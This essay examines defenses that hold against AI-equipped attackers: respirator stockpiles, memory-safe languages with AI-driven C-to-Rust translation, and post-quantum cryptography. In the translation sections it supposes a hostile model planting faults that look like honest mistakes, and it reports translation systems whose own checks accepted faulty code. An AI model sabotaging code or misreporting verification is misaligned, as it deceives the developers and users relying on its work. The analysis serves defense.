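One elastomeric respirator for each of the Federation's 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion at the $50 apiece implied by the Johns Hopkins proposal. Replacing a tenth of them with powered respirators, at the $1,000 to $2,000 apiece that Mulhall and colleagues assume, would raise the total to between about $7 billion and $12 billion. The powered respirators would cost at least twice as much as the rest, so lowering their price or carefully counting who needs them would save far more than lowering the price of elastomerics.

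Giving the same workers one N95 a day for 150 days would take 7.5 billion masks, which would cost $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion at the essay's prices. The masks would expire in about five years, and factories could not make them in time. The American Medical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, claims in Textile World's *AMMA* (2026) that its members can make about 435 million N95s a year and up to 1.5 billion in an emergency. At the emergency rate, making 7.5 billion would take five years.

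The Federation estimates that reusables cost around $3 per worker per year, roughly the price of a mask spread over ten years. A second set of filters halfway through would add to that. These figures exclude the goggles and protective clothing that Mulhall and colleagues expect workers to need in an extreme pandemic.

### What went wrong in 2009 and 2020

The United States bought 104 million N95s for its Strategic National Stockpile in 2006, using one-time funding for pandemic influenza. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, describes what happened when H1N1 influenza arrived in April 2009. Hospitals ordered far more N95s than they were using, and the backlog grew to two to three years. Some hospitals placed the same order with several vendors in the hope that one would deliver. Manufacturers couldn't tell real demand from duplicate orders and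 risked being left with unsold masks. The government sent out 75% of the stockpile's N95s, but many were models that hospital staff had not been fitted for.

That release would have left about 26 million N95s from the 2006 purchase. Refilling was hard, according to Walker and colleagues, because the stockpile traditionally holds products with no commercial supplier, such as certain vaccines, and mask purchases depended on supplementary funding that has since run out. When Covid came, shortages left millions of workers poorly protected.

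Canada let its stock decay. The Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* found that problems left unaddressed for years had made the Public Health Agency less prepared than it could have been in 2020. CTV News' *Decades-long issues with PPE supply sent feds scrambling at onset of pandemic* reports that some items had expired, and that the agency did not track the age of others or have a process for deciding how much to hold. The Western Standard's *Ottawa still paying millions to store expired pandemic supplies as stockpile shrinks* reports that the agency had thrown out 8.8 million masks before the pandemic to save about C$900,000 a year in storage, or roughly ten cents a mask. The agency later bought more than 4 billion items of medical supplies.

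### Masks that people don't wear

Participants at the Johns Hopkins meeting said that hospitals already using reusable respirators got through the first months of Covid more easily than other hospitals. They also treated health workers' acceptance of these respirators as largely settled. In a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers, respondents preferred elastomeric respirators to N95s for high-risk situations, and in a larger 2021 survey about half preferred reusable devices in general. The most common complaint was that colleagues and patients couldn't understand what the wearer was saying.

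Everyday use of elastomeric respirators is less encouraging. *Storage and Availability of Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care*, by Hines, Brown and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of workers at a medical system whose main hospital had adopted elastomerics during the 2009 pandemic. Of 432 people with an assigned elastomeric, 35% usually wore something else. Only 41% of these non-users said their assigned model was always available when needed, compared with 77% of users. A quarter of the non-users kept it in the car or at home, or didn't know where it was. The difference in storage between the two groups was clearest among doctors and respiratory therapists, who move between wards all day.

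The causation could run either way, since someone who dislikes a mask has little reason to keep it handy, and only about a fifth of those eligible responded. But putting masks on the ward is cheap, and the finding supports the Federation's preference for workplace caches over distant warehouses. About three-quarters of the users had never changed their filters. This is less concerning because nearly half wore a respirator for 1% of their working time or less, and a filter needs changing mainly when it expires, gets dirty or becomes hard to breathe through.

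Fit testing may be the tightest constraint in an emergency. At an assumed 15 minutes each, testing 50 million people would take 12.5 million hours, or 156 days for 10,000 testers working eight hours a day. That is slightly longer than Gryphon's stockpile would last. Governments could waive the fit-testing requirement, as OSHA relaxed its requirements in earlier pandemics, but then more masks would leak. Access to fit testing is already a problem for farm workers exposed to H5N1 bird flu. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), describe a federally funded scheme to bring fit tests to workers whose employers have no programme. Walker and colleagues mention another option, a sensor that would measure fit whenever someone puts the mask on.

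### What governments hold now

The US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, which the Federation calculates would last 50 million workers barely ten days. N95s last about five years, so any that the government bought in 2020 and 2021 and has not replaced will have reached that age by the end of 2026. The government also bought 375,000 elastomeric respirators for the stockpile in 2021 and gave out 96,000 to see how hospitals would use them. Mulhall and colleagues assume that it kept the remaining 279,000. If so, the stockpile already holds more than the 200,000 that the Johns Hopkins group proposed as a first purchase.

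A larger federal order looks unlikely. ASPR, the agency that runs the stockpile, wrote in a September post, *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), that the federal government will concentrate on specialized medicines and antidotes, while states, tribes and cities are to be the first source of anything commercially available. Respirators fall in that category. The agency acknowledges that no federal money is dedicated to these local stockpiles, and the Federation reports that many states have started to discard masks as they expire. The Federation had also counted on the White House pandemic office to coordinate its proposal, but officials paused that office's operations in June 2025, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop 'Biodefense' and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026).

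Canada has too many respirators. The inventory table from the Auditor General's audit, reproduced in *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026) by Rebel News, a conservative outlet, lists 162.5 million N95s against a target of 6 million. About three-quarters of the stockpile's protective equipment will expire by March 2027. In the year to March 2026, Canada wrote off more than C$331 million in expired or damaged supplies, according to the Auditor General as cited in CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026).

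The stockpile of 162.5 million N95s clearly overshot its target of six million, but the target is just as questionable. Six million masks would last a million workers six days. For an engineered pandemic, 162.5 million would be more sensible. The money was wasted mainly because so few people used the masks before they expired.

A stockpile of disposables wastes nothing if hospitals draw on the oldest masks first and use them all in time. The largest stock that can rotate this way is

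$$S = u \times s,$$

where $u$ is yearly use and $s$ is the shelf life in years. Ontario distributed 5.5 million N95s in 2024–25, so with a five-year shelf life it could rotate about 27 million. It was buying 25 million a year under a contract from 2021, and the Auditor General of Ontario expects about 96 million to expire by 2030–31. The manufacturers' association puts routine US demand at 450 million a year, which would support a rotating stock of 2.25 billion, about four times what the national stockpile held in 2022. Every large buyer would have to take part, though, and even that stock would last 50 million workers only 45 days. Few workplaces outside industry use elastomerics routinely, so governments would have to accept that most of those will expire unused.

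Respirators are easier to store than medicines that must be kept frozen. They need a dry shelf away from heat and sunlight. In Canada, an open freezer door in December 2024 ruined C$20 million worth of a drug in the national stockpile, and another freezer failure later cost C$2 million.

### Against an attacker with strong AI

AI doesn't change how well a respirator's fibers capture particles, but a pathogen engineered to infect at a lower dose would reduce the margin of safety. If each inhaled particle became ten times as infectious, the worker in the example would have a 97% risk per shift without a mask. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 would leave her with a 30% risk, and she would need a protection factor of 100 to get back to 3.5%. N95s would become inadequate before elastomerics, which is a good reason to buy elastomerics even though disposables would suffice for most natural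 outbreaks.

The system that supplies masks is easier to attack than the mask itself. A stockpile in a few large warehouses depends on inventory software, trucking firms and ordering systems, all of which an attacker could disrupt during an outbreak. In 2009, panic made the order books useless without any attack. A respirator stored at a water plant takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug, and a worker can get it without relying on a computer. It must already fit, and the worker still needs a timely warning.

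An attacker could also persuade workers to take their masks off. In the example, taking a good mask off for a tenth of each shift would raise a worker's risk from 0.36% to 3.8%, slightly above the 3.5% risk from wearing a mask with a protection factor of only 10 for the whole shift. Practice wearing masks beforehand is probably the best protection against this. In July 2026 New York City handed out free masks against wildfire smoke, and the Federation suggests that employers lend out their emergency respirators on smoky days and in bad flu seasons, then return them to storage.

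## Memory-safe programming languages

Memory-safe programming languages rule out a whole class of mistakes in how software handles memory, so nobody has to find each one before an attacker does. Germicidal lamps and respirators are similar in that they work without anyone identifying the pathogen. These programming mistakes are common in C and C++, the older languages used to write most operating systems and browsers. *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, by Intel researchers Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), attributes up to 70% of severe real-world vulnerabilities to them. According to Google (2024), these flaws also tend to be easier to reach remotely than others, and attackers are more likely to use them.

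### How a short buffer lets an attacker in

Suppose a login program written in C reserves 8 bytes of memory for a username, and the next byte holds 0 for an ordinary user or 1 for an administrator. The program copies in whatever name it receives, and C does not check whether the name fits. If an attacker sends nine bytes and the last one has the value 1, that byte overwrites the 0 and marks the attacker as an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. A longer message can overwrite the address of the instruction that the program will run next, which may let the attacker decide what the computer does.

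Another kind of memory error is the use-after-free. A program frees a block of memory, but one part of the program still holds the block's address. The system then gives the block to another part, perhaps to store a message from an attacker. When the first part uses the old address, it treats the attacker's message as its own trusted data.

### What Rust's compiler rejects

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks certain rules about memory. Every value has exactly one owner, and the compiler adds an instruction to free the value's memory at the point where the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value, but no borrow can outlast the owner. At any moment, a value can have either many borrows that only read it or one that can change it.

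In the use-after-free example, the old address is a borrow. The Rust compiler would reject a program that freed the block while that borrow was still in use, so the programmer would find the flaw before shipping it. The program can't free the same block twice either, because only the owner frees it.

Rust keeps the length of each buffer, and its compiler adds a check wherever it cannot prove that an access is within bounds. The compiler can't know in advance what an attacker will type, so it adds a check to the code that stores the name. When the ninth byte arrives, the program stops with an error and the administrator flag stays at 0. The attacker may still be able to crash the login service, which is a nuisance and could be worse in a hospital, but he does not gain control of it.

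However good an attacker's model is at finding buffer overflows, it can't find one in code that cannot contain any.

Languages such as Java are memory-safe too, but they rely on a garbage collector, a process that looks for unused memory while the program runs. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rust needs no garbage collector and runs about as fast as C. Rust can therefore replace C where garbage-collection pauses are unacceptable, such as in operating systems and embedded controllers.

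### What the guarantee leaves out

According to Arvinte and Cornelius, if a program and all the libraries it uses compile without Rust's "unsafe" keyword, Rust guarantees that the program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, and only while that memory is valid, and that its parallel tasks cannot corrupt each other's data.

Many useful programs can't meet that condition. An operating system has to control hardware in ways the compiler cannot check, so Rust lets programmers mark such code as unsafe and take responsibility for it. A Rust program that calls a library written in C also inherits the library's flaws.

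The compiler itself can contain mistakes. Rust relies on LLVM, a code generator that also compiles many C and C++ programs. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley, the creator of the rival language Zig, recalls turning off one kind of optimization because of LLVM bugs, all of which he says affect Rust too.

Memory-safe languages' largest gap is that they do not prevent ordinary logic errors. A memory-safe program can still accept the wrong password. Some arithmetic checks run only in test versions of a Rust program, as Okhravi and colleagues note, so a total that grows too large may wrap around to a small number in the version customers use. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password needs no flaw in the code.

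### Android's record

The best evidence that memory-safe languages work in practice comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Its developers began writing new code mainly in memory-safe languages around 2019. Google published the shares in the table, and Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports the counts.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
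|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

Most of the drop in memory errors' share of all flaws is a real improvement, because the number of memory errors fell by 84%. The rest comes from a rise in other flaws, from about 70 to about 114 a year, judging by the same figures. Rust does little to prevent those, and the rise may reflect a growing codebase or more people looking for flaws.

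*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, more than a thousand times higher.

The ratio is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw. If Google found only one by chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. Much of the Rust code is also young, and some of its flaws may not have been found yet, but if half of them were still hidden, the ratio would only halve. It is harder to know whether outsiders have searched the Rust code as thoroughly as the older code.

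The single flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns blocks of memory, would have made the flaw useless to attackers. It surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently overwriting other data. Not every Android manufacturer uses that allocator.

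Critics of Rust often point to its unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. If those roughly 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C, they should have produced around 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that they produced fewer because programmers write unsafe blocks more carefully and reviewers check them more closely. The blocks also leave most of Rust's checks on.

Google reports that Rust also saves its engineers work. They undo medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and they spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, made by groups of developers that overlap considerably. Even so, programmers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for repairs to tangled old ones, which would make C++ look worse even if the language were not the cause.

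All these figures come from Google, which has many expert staff and has publicly committed to Rust. It also hardened its remaining C and C++ code during the same years, and acknowledges that this may explain part of the decline. A smaller company can expect the same compiler guarantees, but perhaps not the same savings.

### Why new code matters most

Most of Android was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so the drop in memory errors may seem too large. Google's explanation is that flaws have a half-life. People keep finding and fixing them, so code becomes safer as it ages and recent code holds most of the danger. If $d_0$ is the density of flaws in new code and $\lambda$ is the average time a flaw survives, the density after $t$ years is

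$$d(t) = d_0\,e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, close to what the company has seen in Android and the Chromium browser. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A larger academic study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which imply an average of about 4.1 years and a ratio of 3.4.

Suppose a team has added the same amount of C every year for 20 years. At Google's rate, code more than five years old makes up three-quarters of the total but contains only about 14% of the remaining flaws. Rewriting that old code in Rust would be a huge job and would remove that 14%. If the team instead used Rust only for new code, but for all of it, the number of flaws would fall by 33% within a year. With the longer flaw lifetimes from the academic study, the rewrite would remove 29% of the flaws, while using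 Rust for new code would remove 22% in the first year and overtake the rewrite during the second.

However, these lifetimes leave out flaws that nobody has found, even after a decade, which may make old code look safer than it is. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical flaw that could let an attacker take over an Android phone without the owner touching it. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that it was a buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice. Nobody outside Google knows when the mistake entered the file, but age does not guarantee that code is safe.

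More than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to a report by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cited by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Dan Wallach, who ran DARPA's programme for converting C into Rust, said in a keynote that full rewrites are too expensive (Wallach (2026)). Converting existing memory-unsafe code at scale therefore now depends on AI, which makes it a good test of whether memory safety is a defense that does not depend on AI.

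### Eleven days in May

The largest public example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix use-after-free errors and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to move all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had unusual access and a commercial interest in the result.

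The work went through four stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with the model Claude writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others, who had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes.
3. Agents corrected the code until the Rust compiler accepted it.
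4. Agents repaired failures until Bun's existing tests passed on six platforms. The tests are in TypeScript, so the same ones could check both versions.

At the busiest point, about 64 agents worked at once. The job would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year, and that his company would never have spared them. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks, and he removed or skipped none of them. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

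A port of a program from Zig to Rust carried over a counting error that made the program attempt to write one place past the end of a list. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks, so the write could have damaged other data. In the Rust version, a bounds check stopped the program.

The other mistake involved a C library. Bun gives the library a communication pipe to close, and the library finishes closing it a moment later. In the new code, Rust automatically freed the pipe's memory as soon as its owner went out of scope, while the C library still held the address. This created a use-after-free bug. The code compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. One of the AI reviewers caught the bug.

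Kelley objects to Sumner's reliance on tests to approve about a million lines that no person had fully read. The same tests had missed the many bugs that led to the rewrite. Kelley has reason to be unhappy, since Bun was the best-known program written in his language, but he is right that tests can miss mistakes in behavior. His objection is weaker for memory errors in the safe parts of the code, because the compiler checks for those. The remaining memory risk is in the 27,000 or so lines inside unsafe blocks, about 4% of the Rust, and in the C and C++ that Bun still contains.

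The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

### DARPA's programme for C

TRACTOR targets the much larger body of code written in C. According to DARPA's launch announcement (2024), the growing popularity of Rust and recent progress in language models made a new kind of solution possible. The programme's goal, as described in DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to match the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust developer.

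The tool c2rust can already translate C into Rust by fixed rules, without AI. The contractor Galois explains in *CRISP & CLEAR* that c2rust's output is entirely unsafe Rust, which compiles but has none of Rust's memory-safety protection. Galois also reports that language models working alone produce compiler errors and unpredictable fabrications, so its own system combines a model with conventional program analysis.

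MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the contractors, treats a translation as correct if it behaves like the original C on a set of tests. Okhravi and colleagues note that passing these tests does not prove a translation correct and that human judgment remains essential. Their evaluation also counts the operations that need unsafe code, but this measure is easy to satisfy without making the code safer. They describe one team's translation in which an unsafe wrapper was supposed to call the safe version of a function but instead did all the work itself.

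Arvinte and Cornelius, who also take part in TRACTOR, converted a version of the programming tool git. Their system fed about 4,600 pieces of C to a model, one piece or small group at a time, at an average of 55 cents each. It turned 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust. A line at the top of each file made the compiler reject any unsafe code, and the whole program compiled. But one command crashed at once because the code compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and the model had left several file operations as empty placeholders. A developer working with an AI assistant needed about eight hours and $6.50 of computing to get the benchmark running without a crash and one command giving exactly the right output.

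On 80 smaller projects from the TRACTOR collection, each 150 to 3,000 lines long, one of two models produced 75 translations that passed every test, and the other produced 70.

### Does the compiler keep AI from being load-bearing?

In code that forbids unsafe blocks, memory safety does not depend on AI, even if a model wrote the code. The compiler applies the same rules to all code, so a careless, outdated or even hostile model cannot introduce a use-after-free bug unless it exploits a flaw in the compiler. The compiled program keeps this protection without further use of the model, even if attackers have a better one.

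The Rust compiler does not check whether a translation behaves like the original C program. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the published translations of eleven AI systems and the original C on the same inputs and compared the results, excluding cases where the C standard doesn't define the program's behavior. All eleven systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which were plain errors on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations.

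In one example, a C function computes $n(2n-1)$ and the Rust version computes $n^2$, so for an input of 3 the C gives 15 and the Rust gives 9. The translation system recorded this function as passing both automated testing and a formal checker, but the formal check was set up so badly that it never reached the step that compares the two answers. For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the system's released check never compared the programs on an input that exposed the fault.

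A fault of this kind can be a security hole. In a translated poker program, a placeholder function returned "true" for every card. The same placeholder in a function that checks passwords would have accepted every password, and Rust would still have compiled it. A hostile model could plant such a fault on purpose, and it would look much like an honest mistake.

Defenders can check a translated program without AI by comparing its behavior with that of the old program. Hassnain used fixed scripts to generate nearly all of his inputs and no language model for any of them. The comparison found real faults but can miss others. When he planted bugs to test his method, it caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system, so there are probably more defects than he counted. When a translation system had fully compared the two programs on an input that exposed a fault, its check usually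 caught the fault.

AI is more important where neither the compiler nor good tests cover the code. For example, an AI reviewer caught Bun's use-after-free at the boundary with C before the merge. Projects without good tests may also use a model to write them. Arvinte and Cornelius had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, and these covered an average of 88% of the possible branches. If one model writes both the translation and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both, so people should write or at least inspect the tests for the code that controls access.

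The conversion also sends a little money to AI developers. In Bun's case the bill was $165,000, but Sumner's account of the job also advertises the model, which could earn its developer far more.

### When models find bugs in bulk

If AI can find and repair the flaws in old C code, defenders might not need to convert it. Hassnain's results suggest that repairing 50 lines is less likely to break a program than replacing half a million. Repairs can also start immediately. Kelley makes a similar argument that doesn't involve AI. He thinks eliminating bugs mainly takes effort, and he cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig whose developers put in that effort.

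DARPA holds that bug-finding tools are not enough. Google argued the same in 2024, noting that people had found vulnerabilities even in code that automated tools had tested heavily. Both judgments predate models like Mythos Preview, which search for bugs far better than those tools did, so they need a new argument, which the load-bearing test provides.

At Android's historical rate, a C library of 100,000 lines would contain about 100 memory flaws. Suppose the defender's model finds 95 of them and the owner repairs them all. An attacker with the same model may find little more. But an attacker whose model is better, with a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, has a 67% chance of finding at least one. At Android's rate for Rust, the same library would have a 2% chance of containing any memory flaw. The 95% and 20% detection rates are invented, and the C figure would be lower for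 old, well-tested code. Even with different figures, the repaired C library's safety, unlike the Rust library's, would depend on how good the defender's model is.

Programmers also keep changing the library, and each new line of C can introduce a flaw, so the owner has to repeat the search after every change for as long as anyone uses the program. The Rust compiler repeats its check on every build with almost no extra effort.

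Repairs also have to reach users. The Android update of November 2026 fixed 216 flaws, more than Google's figures imply for all of 2024, although the two counts may cover different parts of the system. About 44% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the update, according to Cybernews. Google publishes the corrected source code within 48 hours of its announcement, and an attacker can study it with AI to work out what was wrong. A burst of discoveries may therefore leave owners of old phones worse off. Rust can't help those phones, because the old code is already on them, but it will leave phones on sale today with fewer memory flaws when their updates stop.

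Models that find bugs in bulk strengthen one argument for converting old code to memory-safe languages. Google advises leaving old code alone because few people find flaws in it. If a new model can find flaws that everyone missed for ten years, old code becomes more dangerous than its age suggests, at least until its owner has searched it with a model as good as the attacker's. The same models have also made conversion much cheaper. It cost between about 2 and 31 cents a line in the Intel and Bun projects, though neither figure includes the cost of finding the remaining mistakes.

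Because converting old code will take years, it makes sense to use bug-finding models on it now and to convert the most exposed parts first. These are usually the parsers, which interpret data from strangers. Google explains that a malformed packet sent to a parser in an unsafe language can overflow a buffer and let the sender run code, so it used Rust when it made Android's file sharing work with Apple's. Chromium's developers have likewise replaced their parsers for web fonts and one image format.

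Some C code will remain because firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, often includes chip-specific instructions that safe Rust cannot express. Arvinte and Cornelius recommend protecting this code with hardware features such as Intel's memory tagging, which can catch some overflows and use-after-free errors while the program runs. Intel sells the chips, but the protection also works without AI and covers code that a compiler can't.

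## Cryptography and hardware that guards keys

Memory-safe code closes off many of the ways into a computer, and encryption protects data even after an intruder gets in, because a stolen file is unreadable without its key. Trying every possible key for the most common ciphers would take so long that better AI makes no practical difference, but nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break them. The owner also has to keep the key somewhere, so an attacker can try to steal it or use it through the owner's equipment.

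### What an attacker without the key must do

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of random bits. Anyone with the same key can unscramble it. The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. Its design is public, and only the key is secret.

Suppose a thief has a file and knows only that its owner used a 128-bit key. Without a shortcut, he has to try keys until the result makes sense. There are $2^{128}$ of them, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If he tries $10^{18}$ keys a second, going through them all takes

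$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is about 10 trillion years. On average he would find the key halfway through. An attacker a million times faster would still need about 10 million years.

Energy also limits the search, even if AI designs faster chips. At room temperature, a conventional computer uses at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules each time it erases one bit. If testing a key erased only one bit, testing all 128-bit keys would take about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly the electricity Spain uses in a year. A real test erases thousands of bits, so the minimum is more than the world's yearly electricity use. Testing all 256-bit keys would take more energy than the Sun will ever emit.

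A digital signature, like the one a physical login key makes, is created with a private key and checked with a public key. The two keys are mathematically related, so a forger without the private key could try to compute it from the public key, but the best known method takes far too long on an ordinary computer.

Websites use signatures and ciphers together. When a browser connects to a bank's website, a signature proves the bank's identity. The two sides then use a public-key method to agree on a fresh secret key, and a cipher such as AES encrypts the data they exchange afterward.

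### Hard problems that nobody has proved hard

The figure of 10 trillion years assumes the thief has to try every key, which no one has proved for AES or any other practical cipher. *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* explains that most public-key methods in use today depend on factoring large numbers or on two forms of a problem called the discrete logarithm.

People believe the math problems behind public-key cryptography are hard because attempts to solve them have failed, but that belief can be wrong. In 2022, researchers working without AI broke SIKE, a candidate in a NIST competition for new public-key methods. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

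In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. The hypothesis is that every method of doing this needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. The model's proof is meant to show that a faster method exists, with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, treats the hypothesis as false, although its author had not checked the proof. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation.

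The new method does not help solve real puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its best version tries every possible answer on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, a number far larger than the around $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Knodel (2026), in *When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a cipher, because what matters is how efficiently an attacker can solve the problem at the sizes people use. Still, experts had relied on this hypothesis for 27 years, so a conjecture's age is now weaker evidence for it.

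### Why quantum computers break today's public-key methods

In RSA, a common public-key method, the owner picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product $N$. Anyone who can factor $N$ can compute the private key. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor $N$ by finding a repeating pattern.

The method also works on small numbers. For $N = 15$, we can multiply 7 by itself repeatedly and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and this pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and the second remainder is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the last step takes one more short calculation.

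The $N$ that protects a bank has more than 600 digits, and its pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once and make the wrong answers cancel out, which leaves information about the pattern's length. Elliptic-curve methods, the other main kind of public-key cryptography, contain a similar pattern, so a quantum computer can break them too.

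No one knows of any such pattern in AES. The best general quantum search, Grover's algorithm, cuts the search for a 128-bit key from $2^{128}$ tries to about $2^{64}$ steps, but these have to run largely one after another. At a million steps a second, they would take nearly 600,000 years. Switching to a 256-bit key raises the number of steps back to $2^{128}$.

No existing quantum computer is anywhere near large enough to break RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that some scientists expect one around the end of this decade and others think it may never arrive. The obstacles are shrinking. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, by extrasmall0, describes two papers from April 2026. Researchers including a group at Caltech found a more efficient way to correct quantum errors, and Google reduced the resources needed to break 256-bit elliptic curves.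 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had the improved design but kept the design secret.

Encrypted secrets are at risk even before a quantum computer exists that can break the encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Logins are safer for now, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the login.

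### What the replacements rest on

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, and experts believe quantum computers can't break it. NIST issued three standards for it in August 2024.

| Standard | Method | Purpose | Problem behind it | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 | ML-KEM | Agreeing on a secret key | Structured lattices | 800-byte public key |
| FIPS 204 | ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2,420-byte signature |
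| FIPS 205 | SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | 7,856-byte signature |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. It is easier to describe the problem behind ML-KEM with equations. The owner picks a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes a large table $A$ together with

$$b = As + e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ is a list of small random errors and "mod $q$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $q$. Without the errors, a student could find $s$ by ordinary elimination, adding and subtracting equations until one unknown is left. With them, every addition makes the errors bigger until they swamp the answer.

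ML-KEM saves space by building the table $A$ from 256-by-256 blocks, each determined by only 256 numbers. FrodoKEM, a similar method without this structure, has a public key of at least 9,616 bytes. The structure also gives attackers something extra to exploit.

SLH-DSA relies on hash functions such as SHA-2, rather than on lattices. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to find data that produces a particular fingerprint, which is a search much like guessing a key. NIST has also chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. After somebody claimed a step toward a quantum attack on lattices, fprox noted in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that such an attack would not affect SLH-DSA or HQC. The claimed step turned out not to break lattice-based cryptography.

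### What AI has found so far

Nobody has published an AI-found attack that breaks the full version of a standardized cipher or signature method at the sizes people use. AI has broken a candidate for standardization, improved attacks on reduced versions of several ciphers, and weakened the long-term case for structured lattices. Carlini and colleagues showed that it has also found programming errors in cryptography libraries, which programmers can fix without changing the mathematics.

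HAWK, a NIST candidate for post-quantum signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an unnoticed symmetry in its lattice. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattices. The symmetry cut the number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack produced working signing keys within hours on one server, and that another team attacked HAWK by a different route using GPT-5.6. HAWK's designers withdrew it. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of the reason to use HAWK.

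The table lists the attacks that Anthropic described in July 2026 with enough detail to compare. A cipher repeats the same scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a round.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, smallest version | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{38}$ steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
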